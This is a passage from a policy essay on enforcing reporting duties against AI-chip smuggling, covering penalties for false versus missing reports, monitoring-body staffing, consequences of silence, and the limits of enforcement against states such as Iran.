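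Appeals take time, and a smuggler would appeal just to cause delay. The law could require a company to deposit the disputed records, sealed, with the court when it files its appeal. If the company loses, the monitoring body gets them the same day.

False answers need a heavier penalty than silence because a missing report is obvious, while a false one is discovered only if somebody checks. Suppose the fine for silence is F, the fine for a false report is L, and the body detects a false report with probability p. A dishonest company will prefer lying whenever p × L is less than F. At the chemical weapons organisation's inspection rate of about one site in twenty a year, L would have to be more than twenty times F. If the body could check half of all reports against a second record, twice F would be enough. The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request and for answering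 it falsely, so it relies on the Commission to fine liars more heavily in practice.

The monitoring body would need enough staff to check the reports it receives. The EU's energy scheme is supposed to cover more than 2,000 data centres. If each filed an inventory every quarter, that would be 8,000 reports a year from Europe alone, and at one working day per report the body would need about 36 analysts to read them (8,000 ÷ 220 working days). Software could do the first comparison. If it found mismatches in 5 per cent of reports and each took five days to resolve, the body would need about nine analysts. That is more than the whole North Korea panel had, and it doesn't include inspectors or translators.

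### When silence is itself a breach

A panel that gets no reply has to prove the underlying offence from other evidence. Under a binding duty, the authorities need to prove only that the company received the request and did not answer by the deadline. They can act within weeks, even against a company whose real business they do not yet understand. A government can no longer say that it is looking into the matter, because it either enforced its law or did not. If nobody knows whether a ministry forwarded a letter, the ministry has to show that it did.

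Other companies can then act on the silence too. A chip vendor could refuse the next order from a buyer that had missed its declaration, without accusing it of smuggling, and a bank could close the buyer's account. The American export rule already works somewhat like this, by presuming the worst about a data centre that will not answer its supplier. These consequences matter because a smuggler might regard a fine as an expense. The AI Act's fixed maximum fine for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model is €15 million, which would be around a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Earthmade case.

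The effect is smaller against a state. Iran is legally bound to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites. Britain's ambassador told the Council on 10 September 2026 that inspectors had had no access to the sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them. The agency's board had voted the day before to refer Iran to the Council. The Russian ambassador answered that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National.
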